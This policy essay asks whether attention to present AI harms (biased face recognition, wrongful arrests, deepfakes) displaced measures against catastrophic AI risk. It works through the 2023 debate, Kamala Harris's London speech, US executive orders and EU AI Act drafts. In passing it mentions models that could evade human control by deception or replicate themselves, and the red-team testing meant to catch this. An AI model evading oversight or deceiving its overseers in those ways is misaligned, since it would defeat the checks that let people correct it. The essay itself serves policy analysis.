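# Officials' preference for present AI harms over catastrophic risk

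## Present harms, catastrophic risk and how to tell whether one displaced the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes documented harm. Police have arrested the wrong person because of a face-recognition match, and software that helps decide on loans or jobs treats some groups worse than others. Many scientists and company executives also warn that more capable systems could one day do far more damage, up to human extinction. Governments that write rules for AI have to decide how much effort to give each problem. Some officials answer warnings of catastrophe by pointing to present harms, as Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States, did in a London speech in November 2023. That answer is easy to sympathise with, but it may have caused some measures against catastrophe to fail. Only the record of particular bills, summits and institutions can show whether it did.

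Present harms are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or institutions. Wrongful arrest is a clear example. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid as people who were falsely arrested because of AI.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. If a small group used an AI model to design and release a pathogen that killed a million people, that would be a catastrophe through misuse, but humanity would survive and could recover. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk from which humanity could not recover. A standard definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating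 intelligent life" or permanently or drastically curtail its potential. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes this definition while criticising the people who invoke it. The usual AI example is a population of machines that are more capable than people and that nobody can correct or switch off. The distinction matters in politics because an official can doubt that AI could cause extinction at all and still want safeguards against an engineered epidemic.

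The difference in evidence between present harms and catastrophic risk matters more than the difference in timing. Timing is probably the least important difference, though people often describe the disagreement as one about the present and the future. A wrongful arrest leaves a police file, and an auditor can measure how often a face-recognition system fails on dark-skinned women. Extinctions can't be counted in this way, so the case for catastrophic risk rests on expert judgement and on reasoning from what current systems do. Such judgements can vary enormously even when they concern a machine that already exists. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls that NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

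The possible scale of an AI catastrophe is a reason to give it more weight. Price argues that the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, he uses commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year from about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. If a technology that might kill all eight billion people alive carried the same risk, the expected loss would still be 800 lives. Price considers the objection that such reasoning would forbid almost anything, given a large enough imagined disaster, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. His critics would dispute that reply, because many of them think the true figure is close to zero. Even if one accepts his rule, it is a reason to take a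 risk seriously, and a finance minister could not use it to decide how to split a budget.

Present harms and extinction also differ in whom they affect. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who became president of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the encrypted messaging service Signal, said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. Extinction would affect everybody, so no particular group has a special reason to lobby against it. Whittaker was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who had told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's harms to marginalised people, were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone could say so. Buolamwini also used the language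 of existential risk when she told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that the "x-risk" that worried her was being "excoded", her term for suffering harm from AI systems. She meant, among other things, that AI can kill people slowly by keeping them from health care and housing. Those harms are serious, but they are present harms in the sense used here, and calling them existential makes it harder to see which measure an official is arguing about.

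Some cases fall between present harm and catastrophic risk. An attacker who uses an AI model to break into one hospital's computers harms an identifiable institution now, but the same skills used against a power grid in winter could kill thousands. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the non-profit's director, counts "malicious use" among the immediate risks, although misuse is also one of the two routes to catastrophe. Autonomous weapons, which Buolamwini names beside housing and health care, also fall between the two. A rule on AI-assisted hacking may therefore serve both purposes, however its sponsors describe it.

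### The dispute of 2023

Researchers had been documenting bias and error in AI for years before the dispute over present harms and catastrophic risk reached the front pages. That happened on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale threats, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories included Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

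The letter was broader than its reputation suggests. Its questions ranged from propaganda and job automation to "loss of control of our civilization". Besides the pause, the signatories asked for watermarks to help distinguish real from synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, an auditing system, and official tracking of large pools of computing power. Several of these measures would have helped victims of present harms.

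In early May Hinton left Google so that he could warn about AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a deliberately brief, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that the statement was short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. In its press release the Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing to people across the world, but the sentence newspapers had to print was about extinction.

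In mid-May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to Hinton and the pause letter that AI's risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, accepts that extinction would be bad but questions whether preventing it is urgent. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, which they had not done. This is a fair test of a company head's sincerity but a weak test of the risk itself, because a person can think a danger is real, some years off, and worth preparing for now.

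In June the editors of the journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive, and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating the industry.

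Price thought the editorial was "little short of reckless". He argued that the editors would have needed to be nearly certain the worried scientists were wrong before dismissing a risk of this size, and that they could not have assembled the expertise to be that certain. His criticism is strong against the dismissal but weaker against the point about investment, since firms might profit from talk of doom whether or not the doom is real.

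### The distraction claim and its mirror image

Most of these replies rest on a distraction claim, which is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Whittaker told Fast Company in May 2023 that such talk was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", which she considered much harder to solve than war-game hypotheticals. She said it distracts people most of all from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology and will decide whom it serves. In October 2023, Buolamwini argued that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

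Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI labour, and Emily Bender, a linguist whose work on language models the pause letter had cited, addressed policymakers directly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of real harms includes wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put a real person's likeness into sexual images. They urged regulators not to "fall for this maneuver" by the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) made the same argument two years later, citing the allocation of resources as evidence.

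People often hold two separate beliefs together, though a person could hold either without the other. The first is that the catastrophic risk is small. Meyer (2023) reported in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that Whittaker told a Berlin conference in June 2023 there was no evidence that AI was on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever would be. The second is the distraction claim, which is about whether concern with one kind of harm draws attention away from the other. If catastrophic risk is negligible, the failure of a measure against it does little harm, but one can still ask why the measure failed without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

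Legislators have limited time and governments have limited money, so giving more to one subject may leave less for another. The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms depends on this scarcity. By the same reasoning, attention to present harms could crowd out measures against catastrophe. Price warns against focusing on one kind of risk to the exclusion of the other "in either direction". Researchers have since tested the distraction claim, mostly by studying the public's worries. They have paid much less attention to the reverse claim, which concerns officials and what happened to their measures.

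Displacement occurs when a government or legislature drops or weakens a catastrophic-risk measure partly because of attention to present harms. The opposite is combination, in which one law, or one government's programme, addresses both. The premise of scarcity does not rule out combination. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that societies should tackle both problems at once, while conceding that the work sometimes differs. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address current and future harms together. An auditor with the power to inspect a model for bias might also inspect it for dangerous capabilities, but would need different skills for each, and someone would have to pay for both.

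### Four questions for every case

To tell displacement from combination, and both from the ordinary failure of a bill, one can put the same four questions to each case.

1. Was a catastrophic-risk measure actually under discussion?
2. Did officials name present harms as a reason against it?
3. Did they, or the legislature, drop or weaken it?
4. Did a measure on present harms pass in its place?

Officials can displace a catastrophic-risk measure only if someone has proposed one. A measure here means something a government or legislature could adopt: a bill, a clause in a draft, a budget line or a commitment in a summit text. The pause letter's moratorium was a demand from outside government, so it would count only once an official body took it up. A speech that dwells on deepfakes while no catastrophic-risk measure is pending may be good evidence of the speaker's priorities, but it is not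 evidence of displacement.

How officials bring up present harms also matters. Many mention bias and extinction in the same paragraph and favour action on both, which combines the two concerns, at least in words. To count as displacement, an official must argue that present harms are a reason to reject, postpone or shrink a measure on catastrophic risk. Researchers can look for this argument in veto messages, negotiating papers and speeches. What then happened to the measure is usually easier to establish, by comparing its text before and after the objection. Dates matter because a measure that fails one year can return the next under another name.

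When a legislature abandons safety tests for the most capable AI models, it matters whether it passes something else instead. If it uses the time to pass a law against deepfake abuse, the people who wanted attention for present harms gained something. If it passes neither, the appeal to present harms helped to leave both problems without a rule. A deepfake law that was going to pass anyway is not a replacement, however close together the two votes were.

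The hardest thing to establish is why an official put present harms first. Suppose a minister drops a testing requirement and says that deepfakes are more urgent. She may mean it, but she may also have heard from the treasury that the testing body would cost too much, or from a company that said it would build its next laboratory abroad, and have chosen the reason that sounds best in public. In 2023 officials could choose between different arguments. In the same week as Whittaker's Berlin talk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also attacked the people who warned of extinction, and Meyer observed that he was partly aligned with the critics of big technology companies. Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, and argued that the regulation these people called for could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.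 A government that then declined to regulate could have been acting on his argument while quoting Whittaker's.

A yes to the second question shows only which reason an official gave. Whether that reason influenced the decision has to be inferred. The inference is stronger if the minister raised deepfakes before the companies began to lobby, or if she kept to her objection after the measure's supporters had cut its cost. It is weaker if she also let the deepfake bill die. Silence is ambiguous, because an official may have spent the available time on present harms without ever saying that this was why the other measure lapsed. Lobbying does not rule out displacement, since a decision can have several causes and attention to present harms needs only to be one of them. Public records seldom answer the main question, which is whether the measure would have survived if nobody had mentioned present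 harms.

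## Kamala Harris's London speech of November 2023

On 1 November 2023 Harris gave a sixteen-minute speech on AI at the American embassy in London. She had come to Britain for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two-day AI safety summit, which began that day at Bletchley Park. Two days earlier President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The speech is a good first case because Harris answered talk of extinction with present harms while her own government was acting on both.

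### What she said

The White House transcript shows that Harris began with the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and better harvests. She then turned to its harms, starting with catastrophic ones. She spoke of AI-enabled cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and of bioweapons, designed with AI, that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She described them as profound "without question" and said they demanded global action.

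Both of these threats are forms of misuse. Harris never mentioned loss of control, which was central to the warnings from Hinton and others earlier in the year. Even before she turned to present harms, she used the word "existential" loosely, applying it to the deaths of millions, which would fall far short of extinction.

"There are additional threats that also demand our action," she went on, describing threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether a flood of AI-made disinformation that leaves people unable to tell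 fact from fiction is existential for democracy.

From these examples, she concluded that the definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. She said governments had to manage all of these threats for AI to be truly safe.

Harris widened the term "AI safety" to cover present harms as well as catastrophic threats, without ranking one above the other. She connected the two with "additional", "also" and "as well as", and never suggested postponing or shrinking the work on bioweapons. She did emphasize present harms more, giving them five sentences and the catastrophic threats two, and an audience probably remembers her example of a jailed father better than a definition. But the nearby summit was already about the most capable models, so she had a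 reason to spend her time on what it might leave out.

Harris had a chance to go further the next day, when a reporter at Bletchley asked her whether leaders should focus more on the full spectrum of risks. She replied that civil society should have an equal voice in defining risk and safety, but she did not say that the summit was focused on the wrong risks. The exchange appears in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023), in the American Presidency Project's online archive of presidential documents.

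### How others reported it

News agencies mostly reported both halves of the speech. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) had "full spectrum" in its headline and quoted her on cyberattacks and bioweapons before the present harms. The Press Association's report, which the radio station LBC ran as *Vice president Harris sets out measures* (2023), paraphrased her as saying concerns had to go beyond "existential" fears. "Beyond" can mean "in addition to" or "away from", but the report went on to quote her on both kinds of threat. Neither agency mentioned the wrongly imprisoned father, the example closest to the documented arrests of Oliver, Parks and Reid.

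The New York Times headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", left out everything Harris said about threats to humanity. The White House contributed to this one-sided account of the speech. Its press office included the headline in a round-up, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision* (American Presidency Project), which stressed the ways in which AI was "currently causing harm" and mentioned only "looming risks", not bioweapons or cyberattacks.

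Harris's speech did not choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, though commentators said it did. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) divided people into two camps, those who think AI could kill everyone and those who think such talk is a cover for bias, and concluded that "Kamala has picked hers". It also conceded that she had acknowledged the deadly threats within minutes of starting. Its better argument was that people already jail the innocent and spread lies without AI. That is true, but people also made bioweapons before AI, and that is no reason to ignore AI-made ones.

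Politico described the speech more mildly, as a "gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on unrealised existential risks, in an extract reproduced by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2024). Harris's aides told Politico that they wanted every country, including Britain, to use the American approach as a blueprint. This suggests another motive for the wide definition. A government that wants to lead on AI has reason to present a host's agenda as too narrow, whatever it thinks about the probability of extinction.

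Politicians responded to the speech in ways that suited them. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey, both Democrats, praised Harris for recognising "the full range of harms". The Washington Examiner reported that the Republican National Committee circulated a clip that included her question about democracy. According to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023), Sunak told her that afternoon that the speech had been "incredibly significant", though as her host he could hardly have said otherwise.

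The most concrete complaint was about timing. Reuters reported that Harris had invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy on the summit's first day, which meant some of them might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, said that this "undermines the core focus here". British officials denied any concern. If the complaint was right, the speech took some hours of a few people's attention away from the discussion of catastrophic risk, but no measure depended on it.

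### Three readings of "existential"

When Harris called a wrongful arrest "existential", she could have meant several things, which have different consequences for policy. She may have been appealing for attention to such harms. She may have been making the moral claim that the ruin of one life matters to the person living it as extinction matters to humanity. Or she may have been making the causal claim that present harms can build up until they cause a catastrophe.

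The simplest explanation is that Harris was appealing for attention. By November 2023 "existential" was the word that put AI on front pages, so anyone who wanted attention for healthcare algorithms had an incentive to use it. Buolamwini had done much the same with "x-risk". All four of Harris's examples fit this reading, and so does her hedge "feel existential", which makes no claim about probability or scale. The New York Times headline suggests that using the word worked. But an appeal for attention gives an official no reason to prefer one measure to another, so if this were all Harris meant, we could learn little about policy from the speech.

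Her wording supports the moral claim, because she asked whether each harm was existential "for him", "for her" and "for his family". The next day she said people should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm". Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner who oversaw digital policy, used a similar phrase, "individual existential risks". The healthcare plan, the deepfakes and the wrongful imprisonment are all existential in this sense. The healthcare example is also literally existential, since a sick man without cover may die.

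Losing one's life or liberty may well be as bad as anything can be for the person who suffers it. But extinction would inflict that kind of loss on eight billion people at once, so someone who adds up losses can accept everything Harris said and still think extinction far worse. A defender could reply that adding up losses is the wrong method here. When police jail an innocent man, the state has wronged him and owes him a remedy, however many other people face some other danger. That reply is strong for the wrongful imprisonment but weaker for the deepfakes, where the wrongdoer is a private person and the state has to decide how much protection it can provide. Either way, the moral claim is a reason to act on present harms but not a reason to neglect catastrophic ones.

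In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine pursuing a bad goal, causes the catastrophe. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but are significant together.

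Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with an imagined 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, and years of disinformation hamper attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation alone, and a world less weakened by them might have recovered from the blackouts.

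A cyberattack on an unprecedented scale sets off the collapse in this scenario, and that is almost exactly the first threat that Harris named. Present harms make the catastrophe harder to survive, but they do not cause the collapse on their own. An official who found the argument convincing would therefore want to protect the power grid as well as fight disinformation. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development, together with a network of bodies that watch for harms accumulating in particular sectors.

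Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread fast, but poor evidence that it would be permanent, because those economies reopened. She gives no probability for accumulative collapse and asks for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. She also notes that not all social risks have existential implications, so her argument doesn't apply to every present harm.

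The computer scientists Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made a more modest version of the causal claim before ChatGPT existed. Their paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, takes the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor, such as a war between great powers, raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one, even if it does not itself threaten humanity's survival. The paper describes several ways AI could be a risk factor. Social-media algorithms can polarise voters, whose representatives then refuse to compromise and fail to pass laws that guard against pandemics or nuclear war. Disinformation can persuade people to refuse a vaccine. Surveillance can help a repressive regime last indefinitely, which is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody dies.

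Harris's fourth example, disinformation, supports the causal reading best, because both works describe how it could lead to catastrophe. Her deepfake example supports it only weakly. Fabricated images can damage public trust and let guilty people dismiss real evidence as fake, but the harm she described was one man threatening one woman. Neither work describes how her example of a wrongly cancelled healthcare plan could lead to the collapse of civilisation.

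The father in Harris's example is wrongfully imprisoned because biased face recognition software makes a mistake. Face recognition is also part of the surveillance route to catastrophe that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe. A more accurate system would have spared him, but it would also be more useful to a government that wanted to track all its citizens. Fixing the present harm could therefore strengthen that route to catastrophe.

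The moral claim fits the speech best overall, though the speech also appeals for attention. Harris never said that harms accumulate, and only her question about democracy comes close to saying so. This matters for displacement because, if the causal claim were right in general, an official who passed a law against disinformation instead of a testing rule would only have chosen another way to reduce catastrophic risk. Under the moral claim, the two measures serve different ends, so one cannot replace the other.

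Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also warn that immediately pressing problems can draw attention from longer-term ones, the reverse of the usual distraction claim. They cite writers who feared that COVID-19 was doing this to climate change and nuclear proliferation. They tentatively rank rivalry between states as the most important of AI's effects on existential risk, because it bears on five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best". Harris did not mention an arms race, but she announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI.

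### What the administration did

Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained a catastrophic-risk measure in the sense used here. Published in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. The order therefore covered loss of control, which Harris left out of her speech even though she was in London to promote the order.

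The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days, from companies that were developing such models or intended to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Companies had to report three things:

- their training activities, including how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, and how the company guarded them;
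- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done about them.

Until officials published a testing standard, the reports also had to cover any tests of whether a model could replicate itself.

The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. In practice clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer.

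This required companies to tell the government about tests but not to pass any, and it did not let officials block a release. It was still a firmer demand on private companies than most of the order's provisions on present harms. The sections on workers, civil rights and patients mainly instructed federal agencies to write reports, plans and guidance. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. The health department had 180 days to publish a plan for automated benefit systems, covering how to detect unjust denials and how people could appeal to a human reviewer. The order only "encouraged" several independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to use their powers against biased lending or tenant screening.

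These sections covered problems like those of the wrongly jailed father and the patient without a healthcare plan in Harris's speech. Present harms took up more pages, but the administration imposed the stronger legal obligation for catastrophic risks, so her examples alone give the wrong impression of where the legal force lay.

The measures Harris announced in London, listed in the American Presidency Project's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), leaned toward present harms. Draft rules from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, covered the government's own use of AI in areas such as health, benefits, policing and immigration. Agencies would have to assess a system's impact, monitor it, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, had committed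 more than $200 million to democracy and rights, workers, transparency, innovation in the public interest, and international rules. Catastrophic risk was not listed among these funding areas, though the work on international rules might touch on it.

The $200 million is the closest this case comes to a transfer of resources towards present harms. But the money was private, no government budget line changed, and there is no indication that the foundations would otherwise have spent it on preventing catastrophe.

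The new US AI Safety Institute would address both concerns, in line with Harris's "full spectrum" of risks. It was to sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff would create methods for evaluating and reducing a model's dangerous capabilities, and write technical guidance on watermarks, privacy and harmful algorithmic discrimination. Combining the two concerns posed a practical problem because the two kinds of testing need different skills.

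Judged by the four questions, the autumn of 2023 was a case of combination. Catastrophic-risk measures were under way, and Harris announced one of them herself. She did not use present harms as an argument against these measures, and the administration did not weaken them after she spoke.

### After January 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation removed the basis for both the reporting duty and the civil-rights sections, which dealt with present harms, so attention to those harms did not displace the reporting duty. Three days later Trump issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

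The two losses may still be indirectly connected. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. A president who disliked the civil-rights sections could most easily remove them by revoking the whole order, which also contained the reporting duty. Putting both in one order may therefore have made the catastrophic-risk measure easier to eliminate. This is hard to establish, since the complaint about innovation also applied to the reporting duty, and Trump might have revoked a narrower order too.

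In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center kept much of the institute's work on catastrophic misuse, but its list of tasks no longer included algorithmic discrimination. One would expect the opposite if officials always gave priority to present harms.

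The rules for federal use of AI also survived in part. The Office of Management and Budget issued the final version in March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. Agencies must still test and assess AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. A patient whose benefits an algorithm wrongly stopped, for example, might still get a human review. But the new memorandum prioritizes faster adoption and drops the earlier duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

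By the end of 2025 the administration was opposing some state laws on present harms as well. In his order of 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump presented American dominance in AI as a matter of national and economic security. He accused states of requiring companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he said "may even force AI models to produce false results".

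In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which restored part of the catastrophic-risk half. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Agencies are to decide which models qualify through a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Biden's order had required companies to hand over information, whereas this review is voluntary, and the research service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. But officials who examine a model directly may learn more than they would from a company's account of its own tests.

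The new order also covers fewer subjects than Biden's, which addressed biological weapons and the evasion of human control as well as hacking. The research service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Some federal policy still addresses control. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which says that the systems agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That standard applies only to systems the government uses and places no corresponding duty on private developers outside government contracts.

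## The EU's risk tiers by use, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its officials were thinking mostly of systems built for a single task and the harms those systems were already causing. The Commission's way of sorting AI systems left catastrophic risk almost entirely outside the proposal, so no official had to argue for excluding it.

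### Sorting AI by its purpose

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) divided AI systems into four risk tiers by use.

- The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens by their behaviour.
- High-risk uses would remain legal under strict conditions. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* lists border control, asylum and the courts among them.
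- Some uses carried only a duty of transparency. A company that runs a chatbot, for example, would have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, would face no new duties. According to the announcement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*, the "vast majority" of systems belonged here.

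A system's tier depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system and sells it, or puts it into service, under their own name. The same text-sorting software could therefore be minimal-risk as a spam filter and high-risk as a tool for ranking job applicants. The EU regulates many physical products this way, and the approach makes good sense for present harms, because an inspector who knows that a program ranks job applicants knows what to check, such as whether it marks down women.

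Sorting by purpose also lowered the expected cost of compliance. In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000. If every system had to comply, the total could reach about €3 billion in 2025. The Commission then estimated that "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million.

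The 5 to 15 per cent was an assumption for this calculation. Nobody had counted any systems, and the Commission acknowledged that legislators had not yet decided which uses would be on the list. Kutterer (2024) writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the estimate was meant to counter criticism that the EU was overregulating a young market. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, called the definition of high risk "expansive" and asked Parliament's own assessment unit to re-examine the percentage.

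Both sides of that argument were counting applications, which is a reasonable way to estimate business costs but a poor way to estimate danger. The count might leave out a model that underlies ten thousand products, along with the damage someone could do by misusing it.

### A credit score and a model without a purpose

Suppose a bank builds software that scores mortgage applicants on their income, debts and payment history. Credit scoring was on the high-risk list, so the bank would have to use suitable data, document how the system works, explain it to the staff who use it, have a person oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust. The bank would check its own compliance, as would the providers of most high-risk systems. It would also have to enter the system in a public EU database before using it and monitor it afterwards, and its financial regulator would supervise its compliance.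 If the system rejected an applicant because of her postcode, the bank would be responsible and she could complain to an authority.

Suppose a laboratory releases a general-purpose AI model that can write essays, repair computer code and answer questions about chemistry. The laboratory has no particular use in mind, so the model cannot be assigned to a tier by its purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) make this point about such systems generally in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. If the laboratory offered the model to the public as a chatbot, it would have to disclose that users were talking to a machine. If the bank built its credit score on top of the model, the scoring system would be high-risk and the bank would be responsible for it, but the model itself would still belong to no tier. In its proposal, the Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained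 models only to cooperate with their customers "as appropriate".

Classifying AI by its intended purpose suits neither route to catastrophe, misuse or loss of control. No company sells a model for designing epidemics, so a list of intended purposes will not catch a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Loss of control fits even less well, because a machine that escapes correction is doing something nobody intended. It could also happen in a laboratory before anything goes on sale, whereas the proposal dealt with systems that companies put on the market or into service.

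AI that helps to run critical infrastructure was a partial exception. It was classed as high-risk, so a provider of software that balances a power grid would have to make the software robust and keep a person in charge of it. This would reduce the chance that a faulty system causes a deadly blackout. But a general-purpose model that an attacker used to break into the same grid from outside would fall in no tier.

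The impact assessment helps explain why the Commission drew the categories this way. It set out six problems: risks to safety and security, risks to fundamental rights, weak enforcement, legal uncertainty for companies, public distrust that might slow adoption, and a patchwork of national laws. An engineered epidemic could count as a safety risk, but the remedies were those of product law, in which a manufacturer tests a product for its stated use and an authority withdraws it from sale if it proves dangerous. Even the most expensive option, binding rules for all AI, would only have extended the same requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy to every system, and none of these covered what a model could help a malicious person do.

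The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no catastrophic-risk measure that anyone could drop, so by the four questions set out earlier it was not a case of displacement. Its effect was less visible and perhaps longer lasting, since an official who later wanted to address catastrophic risk would have to work with categories that other officials had designed for loans, borders and job applications.

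### The Council's drafts

EU governments negotiate laws in the Council of the European Union, where the country that holds the six-month presidency writes the compromise texts. Three presidencies in a row each chose a different way to handle general-purpose AI.

Slovenia went first with its draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not "by themselves only" bring the system under the law. Whoever then put the system to a regulated use would count as its provider and carry the duties. The article applied whether or not the system was open source. The cover note justified it on the purely logical ground that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Slovenia was spelling out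 what the Commission's design already implied, and its explanation mentioned neither discrimination nor extinction.

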